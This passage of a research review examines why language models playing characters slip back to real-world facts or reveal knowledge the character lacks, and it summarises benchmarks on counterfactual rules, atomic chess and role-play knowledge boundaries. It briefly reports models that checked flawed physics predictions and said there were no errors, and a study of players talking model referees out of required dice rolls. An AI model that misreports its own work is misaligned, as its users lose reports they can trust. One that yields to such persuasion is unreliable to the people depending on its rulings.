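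Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed that a coherent passage works better than a single false sentence. Replacing the sentence with about 120 tokens of supporting text raised the probability of the supplied answer in all 31 models they tested, with a median increase of 0.19.

Wording also affects how readily a model accepts a false fact. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on false facts expressed in 19 ways. Suppositions ("Suppose London is the capital of France") and commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") were more persuasive than average. Reports of someone else's belief and counterfactual conditionals ("If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France") were less persuasive.

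The wording of the question can also change the outcome. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's reliance on stored answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of [country] is". They also put 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, it lowered the share by as much as 28 and 39 points respectively. The direction of the effect evidently depends on the model, and in a game, thousands of tokens of talk may separate the rule about iron from the moment it matters.

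A model's earlier answers can also make it less likely to accept a fictional fact. Jeripity Venkata showed five models 450 false statements about well-known and obscure subjects. When the false statement came alone before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the model had first given its own answer and then saw the same statement as a "new source", the figures fell to 85% and 84%. A similar situation arises when Tamsin has told the story of the sunken bar and a player then objects that iron floats in her world. The correction must outweigh both the model's stored knowledge and what it has already said as Tamsin.

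In a separate test, Jeripity Venkata told the models which source to use. When told to answer only from the document, they followed it nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Role-play instructions are often less explicit than these, because telling a model to be Tamsin doesn't specify what it should do when her world and ours differ.

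### How often the fact appeared in training

A fact that appears often in a model's training data should be harder to override. In 2023 Yu and colleagues tested this with capital cities and found that the capitals of frequently mentioned countries were harder to override. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test and found a clear frequency effect in 17 of 31 models, but none in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. These two models may have learned from so much text, reportedly 36 trillion tokens, that even obscure capitals are firmly stored. The test may also have missed an effect because Fouilhé and colleagues had to estimate frequency from general word counts, which may not match Qwen's training data.

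Jeripity Venkata measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views and found that, once they had committed to an answer, all five models were less likely to accept a false statement about a more popular subject. Llama 4 Maverick accepted false statements about 85% of the least popular facts but only 54% of the most popular. When the false statement came alone, popularity made little difference to four of the five models. So frequency seems to matter most when something has already led the model to recall the stored answer.

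By this reasoning, the fact that iron sinks should be very hard to override, because it appears in shipwreck stories, physics lessons and figures of speech. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) likewise points to the repetition of standard physics in training data as a difficulty in testing models on invented laws. Extrapolating from the experiments on capitals and film directors to the laws of nature is reasonable, but those experiments did not test it. Ortu and colleagues also found that the stored fact won more often when the two competing words had similar meanings. In Pythia-6.9B, it won almost 45% of the time for the most similar pairs. This is a concern here because "sank" and "floated", though opposites, appear in much the same sentences, which is what the similarity measure picks up.

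What a model has learned about a well-known character could also compete with the character sheet. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, compared 109 established characters with 102 newly invented ones on five models. In single interviews the two groups scored almost the same. In longer scenes the invented characters scored slightly higher on every model, but the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-v3.2. Jun and colleagues suggest that learned knowledge of famous characters may compete with the context as a scene goes on. However, their scores measure general role-play quality, so they can't show whether the famous characters made more knowledge errors.

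### Tuning that rewards truthful answers

Yamin and colleagues suggest that training assistants to be factually accurate makes them less likely to accept a premise that contradicts what they have learned. They didn't test this on commercial models, but small networks they trained from scratch, without any tuning for accuracy, also had trouble reasoning from counterfactual premises, so such tuning cannot be the only cause.

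A comparison between base models, which have only been through pre-training, and their instruction-tuned versions is more informative. Pandere and colleagues measured how often each version followed a false statement:

| Model | One false sentence, base | One false sentence, tuned | Coherent passage, base | Coherent passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% | 26% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 65% | 22% | 100% | 88% |
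| Gemma-3-4B | 87% | 37% | 100% | 99% |

Tuning made all three models far more likely to reject a bare false sentence, but it made little difference when the same falsehood appeared in a coherent passage. Largely the same heads determined the outcome before and after tuning. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning changes how strongly existing components act and does not build new ones.

Other comparisons gave mostly similar results. Du and colleagues found that tuned models generally followed false statements less than base models did, although the tuned Qwen3-8B followed them 18 points more. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), tuning reduced the effect of context on factual accuracy by 40% to 70% within each model family but never removed it. Results were least consistent in the comparison by Fouilhé and colleagues, where tuning increased reliance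 on stored answers by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 but reduced it by 5 points in the Reasoning versions and by 13 points in Qwen3.

Most of these researchers regard rejecting a false statement as a strength, and it is one for an assistant that reads untrustworthy web pages, but for Tamsin it is the fault. A model that sees only "Iron floats on water" can't tell whether a careless user made a mistake or an author laid down a rule. This is the best supported of the proposed causes in training, at least for rules that appear as a single line without context. It explains less about why a model with a full and coherent description of the setting still says that iron sinks.

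Tuning can also make certain characters harder to play for reasons unrelated to facts. Jun and colleagues compared OLMo-3.1-32B before and after preference tuning, which trains a model towards replies that people or other models prefer. The gap in role-play quality between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points. Tuning could conceivably have a similar effect on characters with false beliefs, but this experiment didn't test for it.

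### Thin or realistic role-play data

Fine-tuning a role-play model on few dialogues, or on dialogues set in worlds much like ours, might teach it how its characters talk without teaching it to favor the facts of their world over real-world facts. *SHARP* (Kong, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tests how role-play models respond to true and false claims from other characters. An appendix contains the most relevant data, from a small trial of what four such models knew before and after role-play tuning.

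The trial used 200 claims. Half concerned general knowledge (real-world facts that do not apply in the fiction), and half concerned world-specific knowledge (fictional facts that contradict reality, such as those in the Harry Potter books).

| Knowledge | Base model | Role-play model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | ChatGLM | ChatHaruhi | 72% | 51% |
| General | ChatGLM2 | CharacterGLM | 76% | 54% |
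| World-specific | LLaMA 1 | CharacterLLM | 44% | 20% |
| World-specific | LLaMA 2 | Neeko | 37% | 33% |

Kong and colleagues draw two conclusions. The first is that pre-training gives models much more knowledge of reality than of any fictional world. This is plausible, but the table can't establish it, because they tested the two kinds of knowledge on different models and stories. They used only ChatGLM models and two Chinese works, *My Own Swordsman* and *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils*, for general knowledge, and only LLaMA models and Harry Potter for world-specific knowledge. These differences may explain some or all of the gap between 72–76% and 37–44%.

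The reported scores don't support the paper's second conclusion, that general knowledge is more stable under tuning. General knowledge fell by 21 and 22 points, while world-specific knowledge fell by 24 in one model and only 4 in the other. The paper also pairs the models differently elsewhere, with CharacterGLM built on ChatGLM and ChatHaruhi on ChatGLM2. If those pairings are right, general knowledge fell by 18 and 25 points, which doesn't support the conclusion either.

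The trial gives little support to the view that tuning on realistic data causes knowledge hallucination. If tuning had strengthened real-world knowledge at the expense of fictional knowledge, general knowledge should have held up while world-specific knowledge fell, but both fell. Kong and colleagues did not vary how realistic the tuning data was. They also measured the models' knowledge, whereas Tamsin's error depends on whether the model uses the correct rule in its context or its stored knowledge. A better test would tune one copy of a model on realistic dialogue and another on an equal amount of altered-world dialogue, then give both the same new setting.

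Kong and colleagues instead propose that a model becomes less accurate about facts of every kind when tuning teaches it a character's style. Their main experiment supports this only in part. They asked characters about simple claims, roughly half of which were false, such as that milk is always black. After tuning, error rates rose from 5 to 8% to 18 to 26% in the role-play models built on ChatGLM and ChatGLM2, but fell by 2 to 11 percentage points in the three built on LLaMA. Steering one model's internal activity towards neutral answers did not solve the problem.

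There is even less evidence on whether more data would help. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 worked examples of counterfactual reasoning. Its accuracy rose to about 90% on questions where the premise was merely new, but barely improved where the premise contradicted stored knowledge. This suggests that a small set of examples is not enough to teach a model to follow the premise over its stored knowledge, though it doesn't show how many examples would be enough.

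### Narrators who tell readers everything

The last proposed cause would explain breaches of perspective. Novels often tell readers things that a character doesn't know. A narrator might reveal that silver is hidden in a flour barrel a page before a ferrywoman who doesn't know about it chats with a passenger. A model trained on such pages has the secret in its context when it predicts her lines, and it may learn to use whatever is in the context, whether or not the character knows it.

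The argument also works in reverse, which would make fiction good training in keeping secrets. In a competent novel the ferrywoman does not mention the silver, so a model can only predict her dialogue well by leaving it out. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) shows that novels teach models something distinctive. It compares two versions of BERT, an early language model, and finds that the one trained on books as well as Wikipedia was better at tracking people and their identity through a text. But the comparison did not involve secrets, so this cause remains a conjecture.

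The results of Zhang and of Han and colleagues suggest that models can recognise the limits of a character's knowledge and still go beyond them, but the results do not show that this failure comes from novels.

### Whether larger models do better

A larger model has more stored knowledge that can override the setting, but it is usually also better at following instructions. Within a model family, the effect of stored knowledge often seems to be stronger. Fouilhé and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on stored answers across 31 models. Du and colleagues found that Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models followed false statements less as model size increased, while the tuned Qwen3 models followed them at a steadily high rate from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters.

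Missing knowledge in the small models explains part of this pattern. In Fouilhé and colleagues' test, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any book's author, so they had no stored answer to give. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the results for capitals, which even fairly small models can name, and it presumably doesn't explain those for sinking iron.

Kong and colleagues found a more mixed effect when they tuned Qwen1.5 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters for role-play. The larger models made fewer factual errors overall but agreed more often with false claims from other characters. A larger model playing Tamsin might make fewer factual errors unprompted but be more likely to go along with a passenger's.

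Results from the leading commercial models don't support the idea that size makes the problem worse. Most of those that Jeripity Venkata tested accepted a lone contradicting statement almost every time. In Zhang's scenes, most commercial models kept secrets far better than the open-weight models, among which size didn't help. But when Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5, then a strong reasoning model, in 2025, it did little better than chance at drawing conclusions from a premise that contradicted its stored knowledge. The ability to accept a stated rule may therefore improve at a different rate from the ability to work out its consequences. Commercial developers rarely publish parameter counts, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of size from that of better training.

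## Tests of reasoning under rules that contradict reality

A model can more easily accept that iron floats in a fictional world than work out that an iron anchor would be useless there. Researchers have tested both abilities by changing the rules of a game, the order of a set of categories or the physics of a small world, and checking whether a model's answers follow the new version. Most of these tests are puzzles without characters, which makes them easy to score, but a model that passes them may still let Tamsin's iron bar sink in role-play.

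### A shootout in which misses score

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) starts with a penalty shootout. Two teams take five shots each, a written commentary lists the hits and misses, and the model names the winner. The researchers then change the game so that, in one version, a team scores when it misses the net. In another it earns ice creams instead of points, and in another it shoots a net into a ball. Every version requires the same counting, so harder arithmetic can't explain a drop in accuracy.

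Fourteen models answered 100 questions on each version, and the prompt asked all of them to write out their reasoning. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They got every question right under every rule. The other twelve averaged 96% under the normal rules and 89% when misses scored points. Paying the teams in ice cream did not affect accuracy.

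Some models did worse than the averages suggest. Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% to 48% when misses scored instead of hits. A model that kept counting hits would have scored about 25%, because the teams have equal numbers of hits in about a quarter of the games. L3.1-Euryale-70B, a Llama model tuned for role-play, fell from 88% to 75%, and to 69% when the net and ball also changed places. Albright and colleagues did not test the model it was built from, so the role-play tuning may not have caused the drop.

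Adding three worked examples before each question lowered average accuracy across all models and rules from 95% to 82%, and even DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 88% when misses scored. But accuracy under the normal rules also fell, from 96% to 85%, so the strange rules did not cause most of the decline. Albright and colleagues suspect that the models were unfamiliar with the question-and-answer format. They also caution that the errors may be random and not caused by knowledge of real football, since a separate experiment showed only that models were less certain when they were wrong. This result alone is not enough reason for an author to avoid teaching Tamsin's world through sample dialogue.

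### Chess with exploding captures

A model's training data contains few penalty shootouts written out shot by shot, but many chess games. In atomic chess, a capture causes an explosion that destroys the capturing piece and most of the pieces around it, and a player can win by blowing up the enemy king. Atomic chess uses the same notation as ordinary chess, but a queen that takes an undefended pawn is destroyed instead of just winning the pawn.

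In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (2026), Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions from the chess site Lichess, half from ordinary games and half from atomic ones. In every position, the best move in ordinary chess was a severe blunder in atomic chess. The models chose a move under each set of rules, and the researchers measured how much it reduced the player's estimated chance of winning. The average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under the atomic rules, even though the system prompt stated the rule word for word, as Co and Konuganti note in *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*.

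The models' play collapsed when the researchers removed the rule, which shows that they had been using it. More reasoning effort narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the most telling failure, a model would work out in its written reasoning that a capture was disastrous under the atomic rules and then play it anyway. Co and Konuganti call this "unpropagated refutation". Tamsin does much the same when she agrees that iron floats and then drops an iron anchor.

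Co and Konuganti deliberately selected positions where atomic and ordinary chess conflict, so these are worst cases. The effect was not visible in other positions. This supports the view that ordinary chess was interfering, since a general weakness at atomic chess should have shown up there too. The selection also means that the ratio does not count mistakes, because a single lapse into ordinary chess is unusually damaging in these positions.

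### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Chess tests measure playing strength as well as obedience to a rule. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tests logic alone, using a dataset called CounterLogic. The researchers built arguments from nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, and reversed half of the relationships. "All felines are cats, and all cats are Siamese, so all felines are Siamese" is then a valid argument with a false conclusion. Other arguments had true conclusions that did not follow from the premises. This let the researchers separate a model's judgement of validity from its knowledge of the categories.

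Researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on CounterLogic and five existing sets of problems. The models averaged 72% accuracy when the conclusion agreed with reality and 58% when it didn't, although they were told to reason only from the premises. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

Negation widened the gap considerably, but longer chains of reasoning did not. Whether the conclusion was true in reality hardly mattered for "if A then B; A; therefore B", but the gap was over 30 percentage points for "A or B; not A; therefore B". Invented settings often call for the second kind of argument. If a ferry can be held by an anchor or a rope, and anchors don't work, the model has to reject the anchor, the usual answer, before it can conclude that a rope holds the ferry.

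Joishy and colleagues also propose a remedy, Flag & Reason. The model first answers a separate question about whether a statement is true in reality, and only then judges the argument. This cut the gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. The benefit disappeared when the researchers put both steps into one prompt. The method also helped less on FOLIO, a set of problems with longer chains of reasoning.

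This result seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's finding that models were less likely to accept a false statement once they had given their own answer. The results may differ because the first answer commits the model to different things. In Flag & Reason, "iron sinks" answers a question about reality, and the next question is about something else. In Jeripity Venkata's test, the stored answer and the supplied one were rival answers to the same question. A developer who adds a hidden step before Tamsin speaks should therefore use it to have the model identify which of her world's rules differ from ours, and keep the answer out of her dialogue. Neither experiment tested this in role-play.

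### Keeping some facts and suspending others

The floating anchor requires a model to override one stored fact and still use another. Yamin and colleagues tested this combination on GPT-4o and GPT-5 with yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, on which guessing would score 50%. Each question came with a premise of one of four kinds:

| Premise | Example | Accuracy without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
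| Repeats a known fact | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds a new one | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts a known fact | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and near 100% for GPT-5 |

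GPT-4o still did poorly on the contradictory premises when asked to think step by step. Some of its failures may be due to how the questions were worded, though. The prompt asked whether one event would "logically cause" another, and the premise about deserts left rain's other effects unchanged. A careful reader could accept the premise and still be unsure about the cacti. "Iron floats on water" is similarly vague because it doesn't specify why iron floats or whether anything else does.

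Even fine-tuning hardly helped GPT-4o with contradictory premises. To find out why, Yamin and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on an invented web of facts, then fine-tuned them on three kinds of question in equal numbers. In real-world terms, the questions were:

- If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? The network must use the premise and then recall the language of Spain.
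- If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? It must recall that the tower is in Paris and then use the premise.
- If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? It must ignore the premise.

The networks quickly learned to repeat whatever name the premise supplied. This gives the right answer to the second question ("Italy") but the wrong answer to the third ("Canada"). They never did well on irrelevant premises, even though these made up a third of their training examples. The same networks easily learned to write out their steps when no fact had changed, so fine-tuning itself was not the obstacle.

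A model that picked up this shortcut would make a different mistake about Tamsin's world by saying that the lead weights and millstones float as well as the iron bar. Networks trained on counterfactual questions from the start answered every kind of question almost perfectly, and they learned faster when a special marker identified the counterfactual ones. These were toy networks, and the questions involved one changed fact and two steps of reasoning. Yamin and colleagues also warn that such training can make a model less accurate about the real world.

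*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on more open-ended questions. The models had to explain what would follow in each of 220 hypothetical scenarios, some taken from a forum where authors discuss their invented worlds. Half of the score depended on whether the answer actually stated each causal link that a parser found in it, and half on whether it met a list of requirements for that question, such as staying faithful to the premise. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.3, but these scores are not percentages of correct answers. Common faults were missing steps between cause and effect and "premise drift", in which an answer reverts to how the real world works. GPT-5.4 did all the grading, which may have favoured GPT-5.5.

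In two other tests, the model has to work out the rule itself. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to infer physical laws from plain descriptions of events, then predict new events. In one world, a steady push produces a steady speed instead of acceleration. Six of 15 runs passed every stage. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five of its runs, but failed three only because its list of rules was badly organised. Gemini 3.1 Pro reverted to the ordinary law of motion in four of its five runs.

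No run passed in "Decay World", where every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second. The models almost always predicted the right direction of change, but they often got the amount wrong because they went back to standard formulas. In at least two thirds of the runs that contained an error, the model reviewed its work and reported no errors. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, 2026) let eleven models run experiments in simulated worlds with altered laws of motion, and the strongest model worked out only half of the worlds.

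The model playing Tamsin has an easier task than this because her author states the rule and passengers rarely ask for ratios. As a ferrywoman, she needs to know that a heavier load makes the ferry ride lower, but she doesn't need to calculate the exact depth.

### Changing only the names

A setting can also be unfamiliar without contradicting anything. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, took 161,000 linked facts from the database Wikidata and generated two matching sets of more than 6,000 documents. One set used the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A question about either world requires the same reasoning, so the difference in performance measures what stored knowledge contributes:

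KA = P_R − P_S

Here P_R is the score with real names, P_S is the score with invented ones, and KA is the "knowledge advantage gap". Without any documents, the six models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions about the real world and, as they should, almost nothing on the renamed one. With one round of retrieval before each answer, both scores rose but the gap widened slightly, by 4 points for GPT-5-mini. The search worked less well with unfamiliar names. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap again.

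When Gu and colleagues supplied every document a question needed, along with some irrelevant ones, the models did as well in the renamed world as in the real one, or better. The researchers attribute the better results to the absence of stored facts that could distract the models. This suggests that models can reason well about invented settings if the relevant lore is in the context.

In a second task, models followed links from one page to another. When the names were real and only the links were visible, in 48% of its steps GPT-5-mini mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page. For example, it might reason that Ghent is in Belgium, so its page probably links to Brussels. This never happened when the names were invented. An author can therefore expect facts about the real London to leak into an invented city of that name, but probably not into one called Metrovale.

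But renaming does not remove general knowledge. In both worlds, hospitals have doctors and iron would sink. Tamsin's author could also rename her metal "orrin". A model has not learned that orrin sinks, but it has not learned that orrin rusts either, so the author would have to supply the properties that the word "iron" implied. Gu and colleagues did not try renaming materials.

### Players who argue with the referee

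A player in a game may want the model to get the rules wrong. *Call of Cthulhu* is a tabletop horror game in which a referee decides when an action is risky enough to need a dice roll. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 22 models act as the referee. Each model received the true facts of a scene and a player's description of an action, and was told to demand a roll if and only if the facts implied real risk or difficulty. Three models wrote the 5,376 descriptions, and experienced players checked them.

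Each action had four phrasings. When the player simply stated the action ("I try to climb the wall"), the models waived 3.6% of the required rolls. That rose to 6.8% when the player played down the danger, 9.6% when the player claimed to be an expert, and an average of 17.1% when the player gave a plausible but irrelevant reason, such as that rough bricks make a wall easy to climb. With this last phrasing, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 8% to 43% and Claude Sonnet 5's from under 1% to 9%. The models almost never called for a roll that wasn't needed.

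Reasoning did not help here as it had in the shootout. DeepSeek-R1 was the worst of the four DeepSeek models, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B made more errors than the ordinary version. Two models are too few to settle whether reasoning helps, but this task differs from the shootout, where careful counting prevents slips. A model that reasons at length here can accept the player's argument and develop it.

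Failure rates depend on which model wrote the descriptions. Models failed on 17% of those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2% of those written by GPT-5.4, partly because Gemini's scenes were harder to judge even in plain wording. The period and place made little difference, with average failure rates of 10.4% in ancient China and 8.4% to 9.4% elsewhere.

The game's rules don't contradict reality, since climbing a wall is risky in our world too. Tamsin's passenger has a better argument: "That bar was solid, with no air in it, so it must have gone straight down." This reasoning is correct in reality but wrong in her world. Chen and colleagues did not test arguments of this kind, but if irrelevant reasons work this well, reasons that are correct in reality will probably work at least as well.

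### Broken rules in long stories

A model writing a long story has to follow the rules of the story's world for thousands of words. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checker built on o4-mini then looked for pairs of passages that contradicted each other and sorted them into 19 types. The researchers report one type, violations of the world's core rules, together with breaches of social norms and errors of geography as "world-building" errors. In one of their examples, a lady in Victorian London takes out her iPhone.

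| Model | All errors per 10,000 words | World-building errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.043 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.104 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 0.376 |

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes one world-building error in about 230,000 words, which is longer than most novels. When a story broke a core rule, the rule had appeared on average about a quarter of the way through, and the violation came at around 40%. Two Qwen3 models were less certain of the next word in the faulty passages, by 12% and 19%. Li and colleagues suggest using this uncertainty as a cue to check the text.

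The true rates are certainly higher. When another model planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, the checker found only 55% of them. Two professional web novelists did considerably worse, though they read all 200 stories in two days for a dollar a story. The checker also compares quotations with one another, which suits direct contradictions better than missed consequences.

A storyteller also has the advantage over Tamsin of choosing the subject. A model writing about a world of floating iron can finish the story without mentioning an anchor. Most of the prompts came from existing stories and writing exercises, so many of the worlds probably had no changed laws of nature to break.

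### From puzzles to conversation

Models do best when the rule is close to the question and covers the case directly. Reasoning models already did this without error in the shootout, so a current model with Tamsin's description in its context should rarely get "What happens if I drop this iron bar overboard?" wrong. Models also make few mistakes about invented people and places, as long as the relevant passages are in the context.

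Models tend to fail when the description doesn't spell out a consequence, especially one that depends on a "not", and when they have a strong tendency to write something else. A passenger who argues well makes both problems worse. Tamsin's anchor involves both, because the rule excludes the ordinary way of holding a boat in place, and sailors in fiction usually "drop anchor".

A model can overlook a changed rule more easily in conversation than in a puzzle. The shootout question is about the changed rule, but a passenger who says "Can we stop here a minute?" mentions neither iron nor floating, so the model must notice that the rule applies. The rule may also be thousands of words back, and a game may need an answer too quickly for long reasoning. Even a small error rate makes a slip likely over a long game. If a model slips on 2% of the occasions when iron matters, and a game has 50 such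 occasions, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, assuming the slips are independent.

In other respects, conversation is more forgiving than chess. A chess player has to find a good move in every position, but Tamsin can choose from many true things to say, and some of them, such as "I'll tie up at the landing", don't require reasoning about buoyancy.

The figures will date quickly. The newest model with a score reported here came out in June 2026, and CounterLogic used models from 2024 and early 2025. The finding that working out a rule's consequences is harder than applying the rule as stated is more likely to last, because it appeared in tests of quite different design. An author can check for this in a particular setting by writing two questions for each changed rule, one that mentions the rule and one that only depends on it. If Tamsin can say what iron does in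 water but still drops anchor when asked to stop, the description needs a line about how ferries moor.

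## Questions about people, things and events outside the character's world

If a passenger asks Tamsin, "Have you ever heard of Einstein?", a model will usually have her say no. If the passenger instead asks, "What was Einstein's great discovery?", the same model may have her name relativity. The model may have failed to detect that Einstein is outside her knowledge, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Researchers have tried to tell these failures apart because they need different remedies.

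### Characters fixed at a point in their story

TimeChara, a 2024 test of "point-in-time" role-play, includes questions about a character's own future. Ahn and colleagues took 14 characters from the Harry Potter, Lord of the Rings, Twilight and Hunger Games books and placed them at a total of 219 moments, such as Hermione at Christmas in her first year. They collected scenes from the books and had GPT-4 summarise each in a sentence and list who was present. The right kind of answer depends on whether the scene comes before or after the character's moment and whether the character was there. For example, a first-year Harry should be puzzled if asked how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to school, because that happens a year later.

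The 10,895 questions cover future events, past events the character missed, past events the character attended, and the past in general ("Who is Dobby?"). Nearly half of the general questions contain a false premise that the character should correct, such as Harry being in Slytherin.

The prompt specified the moment and instructed each model not to mention anything later. It also warned that a character who was absent from an event probably knows nothing about it. GPT-4 Turbo, given the correct label, then judged whether each reply fitted what the character could know. On a sample of 50 questions, human judges gave nearly the same marks. The table shows the share of acceptable replies on 600 questions, with and without a remedy that Ahn and colleagues call Narrative-Experts.

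| Model | Later events | Events missed | Events attended | The past in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.0% | 33.0% | 91.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with remedy | 47.5% | 70.0% | 86.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.5% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with remedy | 92.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 74.0% | 90.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o with remedy | 94.5% | 84.0% | 83.0% | 68.5% |

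Without the remedy, GPT-4o failed more than half the questions about later events, despite an explicit instruction. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step, or to criticise and revise its own reply, raised its score on these questions by no more than 2 points. Retrieval from the whole series lowered its score to 33.5%, presumably because some of the retrieved passages described events in the character's future.

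A newer test found a similar problem with retrieval. In June 2026, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels, and every question included an option to refuse. Without retrieval, the model correctly refused 38.2% of the questions that lay outside the character's knowledge. With ordinary retrieval, its score on questions the character could answer rose from 36.4% to 63.8%, but its rate of correct refusals fell to 10.0%.

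The remedy in TimeChara splits the work into separate calls to the same model. Before the character speaks, one call identifies the book and chapter of the event in the question, and software compares that chapter with the character's point in the story. If the event comes later, the software adds a note to the prompt telling the model not to answer. If the event is in the past, another call works out who was there, and the software adds a different note if the character was absent. The extra calls make replies slower and more expensive, and errors in those calls sometimes led GPT-4o to have characters deny events they had attended.

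These separate calls also show what information the models had. GPT-4 Turbo correctly placed 83.5% of the later events in the character's future when it only had to name the chapter, but it stayed within the boundary just 46.5% of the time when playing the character. Apparently it often had the information it needed and did not use it. With retrieval, GPT-3.5 Turbo's check identified 89.5% of the later events and the software added its note, but only 46.0% of the replies were acceptable. Ahn and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo often disregards the instruction.

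Naming a chapter is easier than realising mid-conversation that an event hasn't happened yet. Models seem to do better at the latter when the event is further in the character's future. Ahn and colleagues asked models playing Harry or Hermione, at the start of each of their seven school years, 15 questions about events late in the last Harry Potter book. GPT-4 Turbo gave acceptable replies to every question when the event was at least four years away, but to only 46.7% when it fell in the same school year. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 46.7% at six years to 6.7% in the same school year. Fifteen questions are few, but the large drop suggests that TimeChara is hard mainly because its later events often belong to the same story as the character's present.

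### Shakespeare and the chess prodigy

CHARM, from September 2026, directly measures whether a model recognises a boundary and whether it keeps to it. Han and colleagues chose eight characters from each of five regions: English-speaking countries (the US and UK), Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Each region's characters are split evenly between real and fictional, and between "historical" and contemporary. Only the 20 historical characters answer questions about what lies outside their world. The contemporary characters serve as people the historical ones shouldn't know.

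In the leading example, the model plays William Shakespeare and the outsider is Beth Harmon, the chess player in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. The model answers two questions in separate conversations. The awareness question is a yes-or-no question, "Do you know Beth Harmon?", and the right answer is "No". The compliance question, "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?", has five options. One is true (Mr. Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage), three are false, and the fifth, "I cannot answer that question", is the right answer for Shakespeare.

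Other questions are about 30 modern concepts. For example, a model playing Shakespeare is asked whether he knows what a smartphone is and, in a separate question, what he usually does when his smartphone battery dies. Two native reviewers from each region checked the questions.

Each pair of answers falls into one of four groups:

| | Abstains from the factual question | Answers the factual question |
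|---|---|---|
| Says the character doesn't know the person or thing | Consistent | Compliance gap |
| Says the character does know it | Incidental refusal | Recognition failure |

Suppose a model playing Shakespeare is asked in one conversation whether he knows Beth Harmon, and in another it names her chess teacher, Mr. Shaibel. Naming him is an outside reference either way. If Shakespeare denied knowing Harmon, the error is a compliance gap, because the model had shown it could tell she was a stranger to him. If he claimed to know her, it is a recognition failure.

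Han and colleagues tested six models, listed here from best to worst at keeping to the boundary:

| Model | Recognised the boundary | Kept to it | Recognition failure | Compliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 2.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 15.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 21.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 10.5% | 52.0% |
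| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 8.9% | 72.1% |

Compliance gaps outnumbered recognition failures in every model, by more than ten to one in GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Han and colleagues conclude that models usually recognise the boundary but then fail to act on it. Qwen3-8B recognised the boundary least often but was second best at keeping to it, so better recognition doesn't always mean better compliance.

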